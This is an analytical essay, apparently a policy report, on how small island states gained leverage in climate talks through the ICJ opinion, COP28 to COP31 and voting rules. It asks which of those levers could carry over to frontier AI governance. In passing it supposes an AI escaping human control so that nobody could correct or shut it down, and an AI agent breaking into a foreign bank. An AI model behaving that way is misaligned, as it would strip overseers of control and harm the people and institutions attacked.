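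The General Assembly decides by vote, so an oil exporter could oppose the request but not stop it alone. By March 2023 more than 130 countries were sponsoring it, and the Assembly adopted it without anyone calling for a vote. The Assembly asked the judges what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are for states that have caused significant harm to it.

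Nearly 100 states took part in the hearings in December 2024. Several large emitters argued that the climate treaties were the only relevant law, which would have limited states' duties to the modest ones in the Paris Agreement. The court rejected this argument in its unanimous opinion of 23 July 2025. It held that states also have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment. This duty applies even to states outside the treaties, so a country cannot escape it by leaving the Paris Agreement.

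The court called 1.5°C the parties' agreed "primary temperature goal". This reading is stronger than the treaty's wording alone suggests, and the court reached it by treating the decisions from Glasgow and Dubai as later agreements about what the treaty means. Saudi Arabia and other reluctant governments had let those decisions pass by consensus, perhaps because they seemed to have little consequence at the time. The court also limited governments' discretion over their climate plans, holding that each plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the goal.

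The court held that a state may commit a wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action against emissions, including those from producing and burning fossil fuels, licensing exploration or paying subsidies. The state might then have to stop the wrongful act, and to compensate an injured state that can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the act and the damage. For the islands, this reopened the question of liability that the United States had kept out of the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage.

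The opinion is advisory, though, and the court did not find any particular state in breach. A country that wants a binding judgment must bring a case against a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction. The two largest emitters, China and the United States, have not accepted it in general, so they could probably refuse to appear. The opinion is mainly useful in negotiations and in national courts, where judges can cite it.

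The COP in Antalya was the first held more than a year after the court's opinion. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, reminded delegates that the court had called cooperation a legal obligation, and said that negotiators had "contorted and subverted" this obligation in the name of consensus, according to Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP We Need #6*, a newsletter that campaigns for majority voting. The judges had listed fossil fuel production among the things a state may have to answer for, but the hosts' final text, sixteen months later, did not mention fossil fuels.

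### In the room and out of it

The president of COP28 adopted the Dubai decision without the small island states, which would be defending it three years later. On 13 December 2023, Sultan Al Jaber, who also ran the United Arab Emirates' state oil company, gavelled the decision through within minutes of opening the plenary, while the AOSIS negotiators were still coordinating their response. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, who spoke for the alliance, told the conference that it had made the decision while the small islands were not in the room, and that the text fell short of the change of course that was needed. Delegates gave her a standing ovation, but the decision remained in place.

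AOSIS did not ask to reopen the decision. An objection after the gavel would have been hard to sustain, and the text contained the first call in a COP decision for a transition away from fossil fuels. If the alliance's delegates had been in their seats, they would have had to choose between blocking that call and accepting the loopholes around it. Because Al Jaber moved so quickly, they did not face that choice, but they also lost any concessions they could have won by delaying their agreement.

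At COP29 in Baku, where countries had to set a new target for climate finance, AOSIS and the LDC Group wanted guaranteed minimums of $39 billion a year for small island states and $220 billion for the least developed countries. On Saturday 23 November 2024, with the talks already overrunning, their negotiators walked out of a meeting with the presidency. Samoa's minister, Cedric Schuster, said they felt they had not been heard. They returned within hours. The final decision set a target of $300 billion a year by 2035 for all developing countries, with no minimum for either group. Rich countries had already raised their offer from $250 billion before the walkout, so it is hard to credit the protest with much effect on the outcome.

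The poorest countries had a similar experience at COP30 in Belém. They asked for adaptation finance to triple to $120 billion by 2030, but the conference called for efforts to triple it by 2035, OGN News reports. Panama, Uruguay and several others protested that the presidency had gavelled through a decision on adaptation despite their objections, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

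### The refusal at Antalya

Turkey and Australia shared the presidency of COP31. Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, chaired the conference, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. Their first draft of a *cover decision*, the overall political text that hosts usually want from a summit, came out on Monday 16 November. It referred to a voluntary roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, which Brazil had drawn up as host of COP30. Governments had already failed in Belém to agree on mentioning the roadmap. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026), another instalment of the newsletter, reports that Russia and the Arab Group rejected the draft almost at once.

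By Saturday evening, a day after the conference should have ended, delegates had seen no new texts since Thursday. Several developing-country groups told Chatterjee and Kung that the presidency had not consulted them in that time either, and suspected it was talking only to rich countries.

#### Two visits to the presidency

According to Chatterjee and Kung, island governments went to see the presidency on both sides of the argument that night. The EU and a few AOSIS and LDC members went first, as the High Ambition Coalition, and said they would reject any outcome without the fossil fuel roadmap. The EU claimed that 130 countries supported it. Unnamed sources accused a European minister of using a threatening tone with one developing country.

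A second delegation then went to the Australians, with negotiators from the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries (a bloc that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia), but also from AOSIS and the LDC Group. They asked Bowen's team to leave out anything that lacked consensus, and some said they would block a text that included voluntary initiatives. One suggested that the presidency issue its own declaration instead. Another, from a group within the G77, warned that the group did not necessarily agree with the few members who had appeared beside the EU.

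Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in the groups that opposed including the roadmap. Fewer than 200 countries take part in the talks, so the counts of 130 supporters and 100 opponents can both be right only if some governments were on both lists, as some may well have been. A government can support a voluntary roadmap but oppose including it in a consensus decision, and group spokespeople often count members who have said something different on their own.

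The island states that joined the second delegation may have had various reasons. Chatterjee and Kung's sources mention procedure, the effect on their economies, and resentment of European governments that were buying African gas while telling others to give up fossil fuels. Some AOSIS members, such as Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago, and Papua New Guinea, export oil or gas, but no published account names the islands that took part, so it would be a guess to include the exporters among them.

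The High Ambition Coalition therefore put islands and Europeans on the same side against the oil exporters, much as it had in Paris, but it was much less successful at winning over other countries. In 2015 it had the United States, Brazil and most of the poorest countries on its side by the last day. In 2026 the United States was outside the Paris Agreement, and the coalition could not win the support of even the alliance that most of its island members belonged to.

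#### What the hosts offered

The final text reached delegates after 3 a.m. on Sunday 22 November. It consisted of a two-page decision for the parties to the convention and a longer one for the parties to the Paris Agreement. According to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026), governments would have reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, acknowledged that temperatures were likely to exceed it in the coming years, and called for deep and rapid emission cuts. They would also have aimed, by 2035, to get 35% of the world's final energy from electricity and to expand carbon capture to billions of tonnes. The final text dropped an earlier version's link between the electricity target and tripling renewable energy.

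The hosts referred to fossil fuels only once, indirectly, by having the conference recall the Dubai decision "in its entirety". Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026) points out that in Dubai, the transition away from fossil fuels and the use of carbon capture were neighbouring items on one list. At Antalya, carbon capture had gained a quantity and a deadline, while readers would have had to look up the transition in the three-year-old Dubai decision.

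#### Seven refusals

Ireland's minister, Darragh O'Brien, told the plenary on behalf of the EU that a climate text with no reference to fossil fuels was unconscionable. The UK, Norway and Panama also refused it, and Panama had warned in a letter that it would. The other three refusals came from AOSIS members.

Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, who led the Marshall Islands' delegation, objected to the whole text, not only to the missing words. She called it the worst possible response to overshoot because it would prolong the use of oil and gas. She also complained that her country's partners had come to Antalya "with empty hands", presumably meaning the Europeans on her own side, since the delegation had come for money as well as emission cuts. Ledua (2026) reported in *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31* that she rejected the longer text, under the Paris Agreement. Vanuatu would not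 accept overshoot without a credible way back below 1.5°C. Belize said the text took countries further from the goal.

Far more countries accepted the text than opposed it, often reluctantly, because they thought any agreement was better than none, according to AP reporting in Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026). China, Pakistan and the African Group did not object. "Climate action is not a menu," Pakistan's delegation told the conference. The presidency recognised that it had no consensus, and the longest COP on record closed without adopting either decision.

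Kurum might have tried to overrule the three AOSIS members and Panama, as an earlier president had overruled Bolivia. He could hardly have overruled the EU, whose 27 members supply much of the world's climate finance. The islands' refusal mattered at Antalya probably because the much larger EU was refusing too.

#### Who was to blame

*Global Leaders Fail to Agree on a Path Forward on Climate Change* (Kurmelovs, 2026) reports that the EU blamed Saudi Arabia and Russia. Bowen partly supported this account, telling Australia's ABC that the Saudis had insisted "these words must be out" but that the other side had been just as firm about keeping them in. OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, blamed the EU, arguing that the oil producers had been willing to sign the text, which recalled the Dubai agreement.

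Chatterjee and Kung also blame the EU for threatening to walk out over one phrase when developing countries were ready to accept a text that already favoured European priorities. Jacqueline Peel and Kathryn Bowen wrote more neutrally, in allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* (2026), that the EU had "led a revolt". Mohamed Adow, director of the campaign group Power Shift Africa, accused European governments of expanding fossil fuels at home while demanding roadmaps from others. Brandon Wu of ActionAid said in Democracy Now!'s *A Shameful Failure* (2026) that rich countries had caused the deadlock by failing for decades to keep their promises.

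Many delegates and observers blamed the hosts, according to the AP. The final text had come too late for proper consultation, and the chair of the African Group told Kurum in person that he had shown no respect to 54 countries. Kurum later apologised publicly.

Most of these claims are compatible. The oil exporters set a condition, the EU and a few vulnerable countries set the opposite one, and the presidency ran out of time to find a compromise, if one existed. The claims differ on who should have given way. OPEC's case is weakened because the exporters opposed mentioning a commitment they had accepted in 2023. The EU's case is weaker on money, because it asked poorer countries to hold out for a phrase while the conference failed to decide on the $120 billion target for adaptation.

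#### What the refusal cost

The parties still adopted several decisions on Sunday, including on adaptation, the Adaptation Fund and a new mechanism for a "just transition", though Carbon Brief describes the results as fairly limited or procedural. Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, argues that the talks did not collapse and that the problem is that presidencies focus on cover decisions at the expense of the negotiations. Cover decisions are optional, but governments also failed to agree on the work programme for cutting emissions and on guidance for national climate plans, the parts of the process that deal most directly with large emitters.

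A few days later, Fiji's chief negotiator, Sivendra Michael, wrote that small islands had been right to reject a text that made no reference to fossil fuels, according to Solomon Times' *Pacific states were right to refuse a weak COP31 deal* (2026). The refusal kept the Dubai decision, which remains in force, as the parties' latest joint statement on fossil fuels. The Antalya text would have given reluctant governments a newer and vaguer one to cite. But those who refused it lost a reaffirmation of the 1.5°C goal and a call for rich countries to provide adaptation finance. Neither side lost anything that would have obliged a large emitter to burn less fossil fuel.

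Some governments have started to work around the problem. About 60 countries met in April 2026 for the first conference devoted to phasing out fossil fuels, and around 80 signed the electricity target in Antalya as a separate pledge. Fossil fuel exporters cannot block such coalitions, but they do not have to join them. These coalitions are clubs, but so far they lack the penalties that Nordhaus thought a club needed.

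### Whether voting would help

Regenvanu told AFP during the conference that a small group of states had to stop blocking progress for the rest. Three proposals at COP31 would have changed how the parties make decisions.

In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending Articles 7 and 18 of the convention so that the parties can vote as a last resort when they cannot reach consensus. Goodfellow reports that on 9 November 2026 the conference held the item "in abeyance", meaning it stayed on the agenda but nobody discussed it.

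Tuvalu asked for less than this, requesting a working group to examine the options for voting when talks deadlock. The first draft of the cover decision partly met this request. Under it, the presidencies of COP31, COP32 and COP33 would have led consultations on how the parties make decisions, with a dialogue in June 2027. But the same passage described the process as "consensus based" and did not provide for the working group.

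Panama went furthest, demanding in its letter that countries decide by simple majority when consensus fails. That would end each country's power to block decisions, and Panama was using this power to press for the change, saying it would object to any outcome that left the current rules alone.

#### Counting the votes

The islands and their usual allies would have a narrow majority if they all voted together. AOSIS and the LDC Group have 75 members between them, counting the seven joint members once. The EU votes on behalf of its 27 member states and has no extra vote, so the convention's 198 parties have 197 votes. Together, the three groups would have 102 of those votes.

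| Rule, if every party votes | Votes needed | AOSIS, LDC Group and EU (102 votes) | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 99 | Enough, with 3 to spare | 99 |
| Two-thirds | 132 | 30 short | 66 |
| Three-quarters | 148 | 46 short | 50 |

Under Panama's rule, the three groups could narrowly pass a decision by themselves. Under a two-thirds rule, they could easily block one but would need 30 more votes to pass one. The EU claimed that the roadmap had 130 supporters. If that was accurate and all of them had voted for it, they would have been two votes short of the two-thirds threshold. In practice, the thresholds would be lower because abstentions and absent delegations do not count.

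But the three groups did not come close to voting together at Antalya. The governments that refused the final text had 33 votes: 27 from the EU and one each from the UK, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize. Those votes would not have blocked it under any of the three rules. With majority voting, the conference could have adopted a text that didn't mention fossil fuels over the Marshall Islands' objection, and many AOSIS members might have voted for it.

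Supporters of voting can reply that the hosts would have written a different text under a voting rule. Bowen's team had to find words that Saudi Arabia would accept. With a two-thirds threshold, they could have looked for words that 132 governments would accept, and the roadmap might have stayed in. This seems right, but it also means that small states would gain from voting only when they can attract a large majority, as Vanuatu did in the General Assembly. Consensus protects them better when they are alone or divided.

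The rules are also hard to change. The parties can adopt the missing voting rule only by consensus, so any exporter can block it. Papua New Guinea and Mexico chose an amendment because the convention lets the parties adopt one by a three-quarters vote. But the amendment would take effect only after three-quarters of the parties had ratified it, and only for those that had. The meetings under the Paris Agreement would probably need a matching change. The item is also in abeyance, which would have to end before the parties could vote.

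Governments could not agree on the agenda item about decision-making either. Under Rule 16, it goes automatically to COP32 in Ethiopia, where the parties will need consensus to settle it.

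## Which sources of the islands' leverage exist in frontier AI

The climate talks may be stuck, but they give small islands more influence than most governments have over AI. Most large emitters still attend a yearly meeting where an island can delay a text, and argue there about a temperature limit that the islands chose. The table lists seven features that have helped the islands, with the nearest equivalent of each in frontier AI.

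| Feature | Climate talks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable worst-affected states | Low-lying islands that could lose their territory | Different states for different harms, and none in particular if humans lose control of AI |
| Harm traceable to its source | Clear national shares of emissions, but disputed links to single disasters | Few developers to suspect, but job losses and attacks with copied models are hard to trace |
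| Measurable limit to demand | 1.5°C | Several candidates, none widely agreed |
| Trusted scientific body | The IPCC, since 1988 | A new UN panel, with much of the evidence inside companies |
| Forum that needs everyone's consent | The COP | None |
| Admitted responsibility of the powerful | In the 1992 convention | Warnings from companies, but no comparable duty on governments |
| Partners among the powerful | The EU and, in 2015, the United States | Some European governments and, on the UN's role, China |

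The biggest difference is that AI has no equivalent forum. The islands' power to delay climate talks gave them leverage because large emitters wanted the meeting under way to produce an agreed text. No negotiation on AI needs the agreement of Barbados or Vanuatu, and the United States and China have begun to settle matters between themselves.

AI also has no equivalent of the responsibility that rich countries accepted in 1992, when they agreed to lead in cutting emissions and to help poorer countries with the costs. The International Court of Justice reaffirmed that principle in its climate opinion, taking account of past emissions and countries' different capacities (ICAS, *From Ethics to Law*). The heads of AI companies have been much franker about the dangers of their products than oil executives were about theirs. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer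 AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that these warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. But the warnings don't commit the companies to pay for any harm, and they commit governments to even less.

The scientific body is a closer match, at least on paper. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN's panel on AI warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. António Guterres cited such dangers when he opened the General Assembly's debate. Less than an hour later, Donald Trump told the same audience that the people worried about AI were the ones who had been wrong about global warming. He was alluding to the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, which the islands had obtained in Paris. A scientific panel evidently does not persuade every government, even after three decades of work. The AI panel also has a problem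 that the IPCC never had, because many of the facts about a frontier model are available only to the company that trained it, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide from a mountain in Hawaii without relying on oil companies.

Partners may be the easiest of the seven sources of leverage to acquire. The leaders of France, Finland and Norway have all called for some control over frontier models. None of them can deliver what the United States delivered in Paris, but alliances can change quickly. Tony de Brum and Todd Stern shared a platform in Paris, and King recalled at the time that they had been bitterly at odds over loss and damage three years earlier.

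### Who would be worst affected

The islands' moral claim is that they stand to lose more than anyone else and did almost nothing to cause the problem. Only the second part applies to the danger that most worries AI researchers, which is that people could lose control of an AI system, so that it pursued its own goals and nobody could correct it or shut it down. The victims would include Americans and Chinese, so Barbados could not claim that it would suffer first. It could still say that it had not built the system, but so could about 190 other governments.

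The islands spent years persuading other countries that their cause was everyone's. States without frontier AI would not have to do this for loss of control of AI, because the danger is shared and even a government that cares only about its own citizens already has a reason to act. The shared danger justifies having rules, but it doesn't show that these states should help negotiate them. The countries with frontier AI can answer that protecting themselves will protect everyone. States without it would have to show that those countries are likely to get it wrong, perhaps because they are racing each other, and that including other states would help.

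Some states have a better claim if the harm is something less than a global catastrophe.

#### Jobs

The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, because office work is more common in rich countries. On that measure, the states with the most power over AI are also the worst affected. Poorer countries have a stronger claim to be at risk where many people depend on one exposed industry. The clearest example is the Philippines, where call centres and other outsourcing firms employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, mostly serving foreign clients. India has a similar industry and far more diplomatic influence.

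It would be hard to show who caused such losses. A client in Texas that does not renew a contract in Manila may have bought an AI system, or may have cut its budget. The obvious remedies are taxes, retraining and trade terms, which have little to do with how a company trains a frontier model.

#### Cyberattack

In November 2022 attackers knocked Vanuatu's government network offline for about a month, and civil servants went back to pen and paper. Costa Rica had declared a national emergency that May after criminals attacked its ministries. Neither attack seems to have involved AI, but both show how much damage an attacker can do to a state with few specialists to defend it. Models that find and exploit software flaws would make such attacks cheaper. Small states can therefore plausibly claim to be worse affected than the countries that develop the models.

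Harm is easier to trace to its source in AI than in climate change, up to a point. If a company's own agent broke into a Barbadian bank, as in Mia Mottley's example, investigators would have only a few developers to ask, and the right one would probably have records. They would have much less evidence if a criminal had downloaded a model and run it privately. Tran cites research showing that openly available models trailed companies' closed ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks. If that gap persists, an attack that requires a traceable closed model may be possible with a downloaded one a year later.

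#### Dependence

*The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox* (Shareef, 2026) provides the evidence that concerns islands most directly, drawing on the AI strategies of 14 small island states and consultations with practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea. It describes a minister who must choose between using a foreign cyclone model that nobody in the country can inspect and having no early warning. The Maldives has 1,190 islands spread over 90,000 square kilometres, so hosting such systems itself would be very expensive. Shareef estimates that training a large model takes 10²³ to 10²⁴ calculations, which is beyond the computing power of any of these countries.

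Shareef found the same difficulties recurring, including dependence on suppliers, little chance of buying on good terms, and governments skipping their own safeguards in emergencies. These findings are better evidence that islands are weak than that they have been harmed. Islands also import their aircraft and medicines, and a supplier can argue that its cyclone forecast saves lives. Islands would be harmed if the supplier withdrew the system, raised the price or changed the model without telling anyone, and so far Shareef has shown mainly that they could do little about it.

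The Philippines and India thus have the strongest claim to be harmed by AI through job losses, small states with weak cyber defences through cyberattacks, and island states through dependence. These countries may not want the same thing. A government worried about losing outsourcing work might prefer slower AI progress, while one that needs cyclone warnings wants better models at a lower price. AOSIS has always had divisions too, but its members all share the threat of rising seas.

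### Looking for an AI version of 1.5°C

The 1.5°C goal was useful because it was a single number that described the harm, and scientists could measure warming without the emitters' help. It also became a legally anchored goal over time, according to three Cambridge legal scholars interviewed in Verfassungsblog's *Once the Lawyers Move In, You Know the Problem Is Serious* (2026). No AI threshold has all of these properties.

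The closest in form is a limit on the computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, at least ten times the scale Shareef says is beyond the islands' reach. The number is simple, and regulators can apply it before anyone gets hurt. But it measures the activity rather than the damage, as a cap on the size of power stations would. Developers also learn to do more with the same computing, so any fixed limit protects less over time. And outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own report of the total.

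A limit on what models can do would address the harm more directly. Governments might agree, for instance, that nobody should release a model that can disable a national power grid without human help, but they would then need to agree on how to test for that ability. Tran doubts this would be easy, because experts are too uncertain about how these models behave to agree on what counts as safe, so each government judges by its own politics and tolerance for risk.

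The broader current demands on AI include no numerical target. Participants at the Bridgetown summit wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, Xinhua reported, and Guterres asked the General Assembly in September for "responsible pacing" of AI. These demands resemble the 1992 climate convention's aim of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, which almost every government could accept because it did not define "dangerous". The 1.5°C goal did not appear in a treaty until the Paris Agreement, 23 years later.

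A small state could check one kind of threshold using its own records. Shareef's proposed rule on changes to AI models in public services would require 30 days' notice and limit differences in the true positive rate, the share of qualifying people whom the system correctly identifies, to five percentage points. If a new version found 90% of eligible applicants in the capital but only 80% on the outer islands, it would fail. A ministry could run this test itself. The rule would constrain suppliers, but it would not limit how powerful a model a company may train.

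### What the powerful would lose by settling alone

If affected states do find a good demand, how much they can get depends on what happens if the powerful states refuse. In a simple bargaining model, they can get at most what the powerful states would lose by settling without them. If they asked for more, the powerful states would be better off settling without them.

Powerful countries gain from a universal deal only if it is worth more to them, after concessions, than the best arrangement they can reach without everyone else. The difference between the two values, before any concessions, is the most that the other countries can extract in total. Suppose a universal deal is worth 10 to the powerful countries and their best alternative is worth 4. The others can then ask for up to 6. If the two leading powers can make a deal of their own worth 9, the others can ask for only 1, however many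 of them there are and however unjust the outcome.

So far the model counts only what the powers gain from restraining each other. A universal deal might bring them two further benefits. Wide approval could make the rules look legitimate, which might make them last longer and easier to enforce (L). And rules that applied everywhere would stop AI work from moving to countries outside the deal (R). The limit then becomes:

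M = U + L + R − F

where M is the most that the other states can extract, and is zero if the sum is negative. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented case | U | L | R | F | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The powers have no good alternative | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Two powers can settle most of it themselves | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| They also value wide approval | 10 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
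| AI work could also move elsewhere | 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Two powers do better without the others | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

If a deal between the two powers is worth 9, legitimacy and relocation must together be worth 5 before the other countries are as strong as they were in the first case. The two powers might do better alone, because a small group can agree on stricter terms or agree sooner. The other countries would then get nothing until legitimacy and relocation made up the difference.

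#### How the model fits the climate talks

In Copenhagen, a few large emitters were happy to fall back on their own accord, and the islands got only a promise of a review. In Paris, the islands got more because the French hosts feared another Copenhagen and had only a poor fallback. At Antalya, the oil exporters had nothing to lose if the talks failed, so nobody could get them to accept a mention of fossil fuels, not even the EU with its size.

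Consensus matters in the model because it changes F. When one objection can block the whole text, powerful countries must compare a deal that includes Tuvalu with no deal at all. If a club can proceed without Tuvalu, Tuvalu can extract only as much as the others would lose by its absence, which is close to nothing. COP presidents have weakened this leverage by overruling lone objectors, so in practice it takes a group to block a text.

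#### What legitimacy and relocation are worth in AI

The two countries that hold the capability, China and the United States, probably value legitimacy very differently. China, with its partners in the G77, has some use for UN approval, while the Trump administration sees it as a drawback, if anything. A later American government might value it more, as the Obama administration did on climate, and that change would help the affected states more than most things they could do themselves.

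Relocation is a more serious threat in principle, because companies can put data centres almost anywhere with enough electricity. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which 16% of AI start-ups said they were considering either giving up AI or moving abroad because of the EU's planned AI Act. That is weak evidence about frontier developers, since start-ups have less to move and businesses often threaten to leave while a law is still in draft. The United States can also prevent much relocation on its own by refusing to sell chips, so it has less need of a treaty to stop other countries from using them. Nvidia, an American company, had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in 2023, according to Low (2025), in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly*.

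Any benefit from relocation would go mainly to countries where the work might plausibly move, such as the Gulf states, India and Singapore. Low describes Singapore as neutral ground where Google and Meta run research centres alongside Alibaba and Huawei, and warns that others cannot fully copy the model. An atoll could in theory try a cheaper version by offering AI companies a legal home. The Marshall Islands already does this for ships, and its registry, one of the world's largest, has given it an unusual voice in talks on shipping emissions. But an AI company's registered address matters much less than the location of its chips.

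Powerful governments want different things and can change their minds, but the model treats them as having a single set of fixed preferences. Much of the islands' diplomacy has consisted of changing what other governments wanted. The limits of that approach are best studied in a field where powerful governments have wanted the same thing for 80 years.

### The nuclear counter-case

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. No country has a stronger claim to be the injured party, and in 2014 the Marshallese government tried to use that claim in court. Tony de Brum helped bring the case, and little more than a year later he was organising the High Ambition Coalition. The same small state and diplomat therefore ran two campaigns against much stronger countries at nearly the same time.

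On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed nine applications at the International Court of Justice, one against each nuclear-armed state. It accused them of breaching their duty to negotiate disarmament under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and customary law. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* explains that only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan proceeded, because those states had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea had not, and none agreed to appear.

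In October 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether the nuclear states had broken the law, because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. The judges split nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases and eight to eight in the British case, which the president decided with his casting vote.

The ICJ's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) summarises the court's rather technical reasoning that a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or must have known, that the other side opposed its position. The Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico in February 2014 that nuclear states were failing in their legal obligations. But the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, Britain did not attend, and the statement did not say what Britain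 in particular had done wrong. The Marshall Islands also pointed to the two countries' UN votes on disarmament, but the judges replied that a vote on a resolution with many parts cannot by itself prove a dispute about one of them.

A government that wanted to sue over AI could easily avoid this mistake by writing to the state concerned, naming the breach and waiting for an answer. It would still need that state's consent, and the United States and China are among those that have not accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. States that have accepted it can also narrow their terms. In 2017 Britain excluded most cases about nuclear weapons and began requiring six months' warning of any claim. The Marshall Islands could also cite a treaty that required nuclear states to negotiate, and no such treaty exists for AI.

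#### A ban without the nuclear states

Meanwhile, other non-nuclear governments were trying to write the rule themselves. They adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the UN on 7 July 2017, by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against, and Singapore, an AOSIS member, abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty, which took effect in January 2021.

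Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty could write as strong a text as they liked because the states with the weapons had stayed away. But as IRSEM, France's military research institute, points out in *The TPNW enters into force*, the ban binds only its members, all of which had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In Paris, the islands had to accept the wording "pursuing efforts" because the large emitters were part of the negotiations. Affected states that negotiated an AI treaty by themselves would face the same choice between a strong text and the signatures of the countries with the computing power.

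*Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article in the Nonproliferation Review, tests whether pressure from neighbours leads states to commit to the treaty. It covers 197 states, of which 68 had ratified the treaty and 27 had only signed it. For each state, it measures the share of regional partners that signed or joined before the treaty took effect. For example, nine of Jamaica's 12 partners in the Caribbean Community had done so. A state was significantly more likely to commit if more of its partners had.

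But the pressure worked only on states that had already made similar promises and did not think joining would weaken their security. The article counts 44 states that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, and concludes that these states put security before norms. Governments that see frontier AI as vital to their security will probably react the same way to a treaty that requires them to stop building it.

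#### The case for patience

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty say critics judge it by the wrong standard. Herzog (2025), in *Dual-Track Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that those who fault the treaty because nuclear states oppose it usually misunderstand its model, which gives civil society a larger role and works over a longer period than older agreements. According to World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working*, campaigners never expected the nuclear states to join at once and want to build a stigma against the weapons over time. Toda Peace Institute's *After five years what impact has the nuclear ban treaty had* gives a concrete result: financial institutions with at least $4.7 trillion in assets refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons.

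A stigma that made financing more expensive might affect AI companies sooner than nuclear weapons producers, because AI companies raise enormous sums from private investors, while governments pay for nuclear weapons and can replace money that banks withhold. However, AI is harder to stigmatise because people use it for everyday tasks such as homework. The $4.7 trillion figure also does not show how many of those institutions changed their policies because of the treaty.

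The nuclear ban treaty does seem to have given its members a way to help victims. *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that at their first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, members agreed on an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear weapons and tests. They put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Small islands have had similar trouble getting money for loss and damage, but the rich countries they asked were part of the climate talks, while the nuclear powers remain outside the treaty.

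The model does not account for norms, which can change what the powerful want. But norms work slowly, whereas Guterres wants a framework for AI within a year, and the nuclear-armed states still have their weapons despite norms against them.

### Levers that do not need compute

States without frontier AI have four other sources of leverage available. In the model, each is useful only if it gives the powerful more to lose by settling matters among themselves or more to gain from a wider deal.

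#### General Assembly votes

AOSIS and the LDC Group together have 73 votes in the General Assembly, not counting the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not UN members. If every UN member voted, they would need 24 more for a simple majority, which the EU alone could supply. They can sometimes win many more. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly backed the court's climate opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2026). Those 141 votes would also have met a two-thirds threshold in the climate talks.

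The resolution is not binding (IISD, *UN Initiates Follow up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). One delegate who criticised it called the court's approach an overreach into state sovereignty, and her government can still ignore the resolution. A lopsided vote can embarrass the losing side, which makes legitimacy more valuable to any government that cares about it. Such a vote probably affects the Chinese government more than the US government, at least for now.

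#### A court opinion on AI

The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on AI, and no great power could veto the request. The most promising question would be narrow: what must a state do to stop companies on its territory from causing serious harm abroad? The court has held since 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Its climate opinion developed the related duty of *due diligence*, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, predicts that some states will use the court's reasoning to press for more environmental protection in military activities, including those in cyberspace. It lists due diligence among the ideas that might carry over to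 cyber operations. Extending the duty to cover an AI agent that breaks into a foreign bank would then be a fairly small step.

If asked for an advisory opinion on AI, the International Court of Justice would have much less to draw on than it did for climate, when it had three decades of treaties, COP decisions and IPCC reports. The judges might then give a vague answer, which those with frontier AI could cite as proof that the law does not restrict them. An opinion would also take time. Vanuatu announced its campaign for the climate opinion in September 2021, and the court issued it in July 2025.

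The court's opinion on nuclear weapons is a warning here too. The Assembly requested it in 1994. In 1996 the judges could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake, but they agreed unanimously that states must negotiate disarmament in good faith. The Marshall Islands relied on that duty in the cases it filed in 2014, which failed.

#### Pooled market access

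A government can set conditions for selling AI to its ministries without passing a law. Officials and others in Trinidad and Tobago told UNDP that contracts were a way to govern AI before regulation was in place, because a ministry can ask a supplier hard questions before signing. Island states could also pool their buying power, as Shareef recommends.

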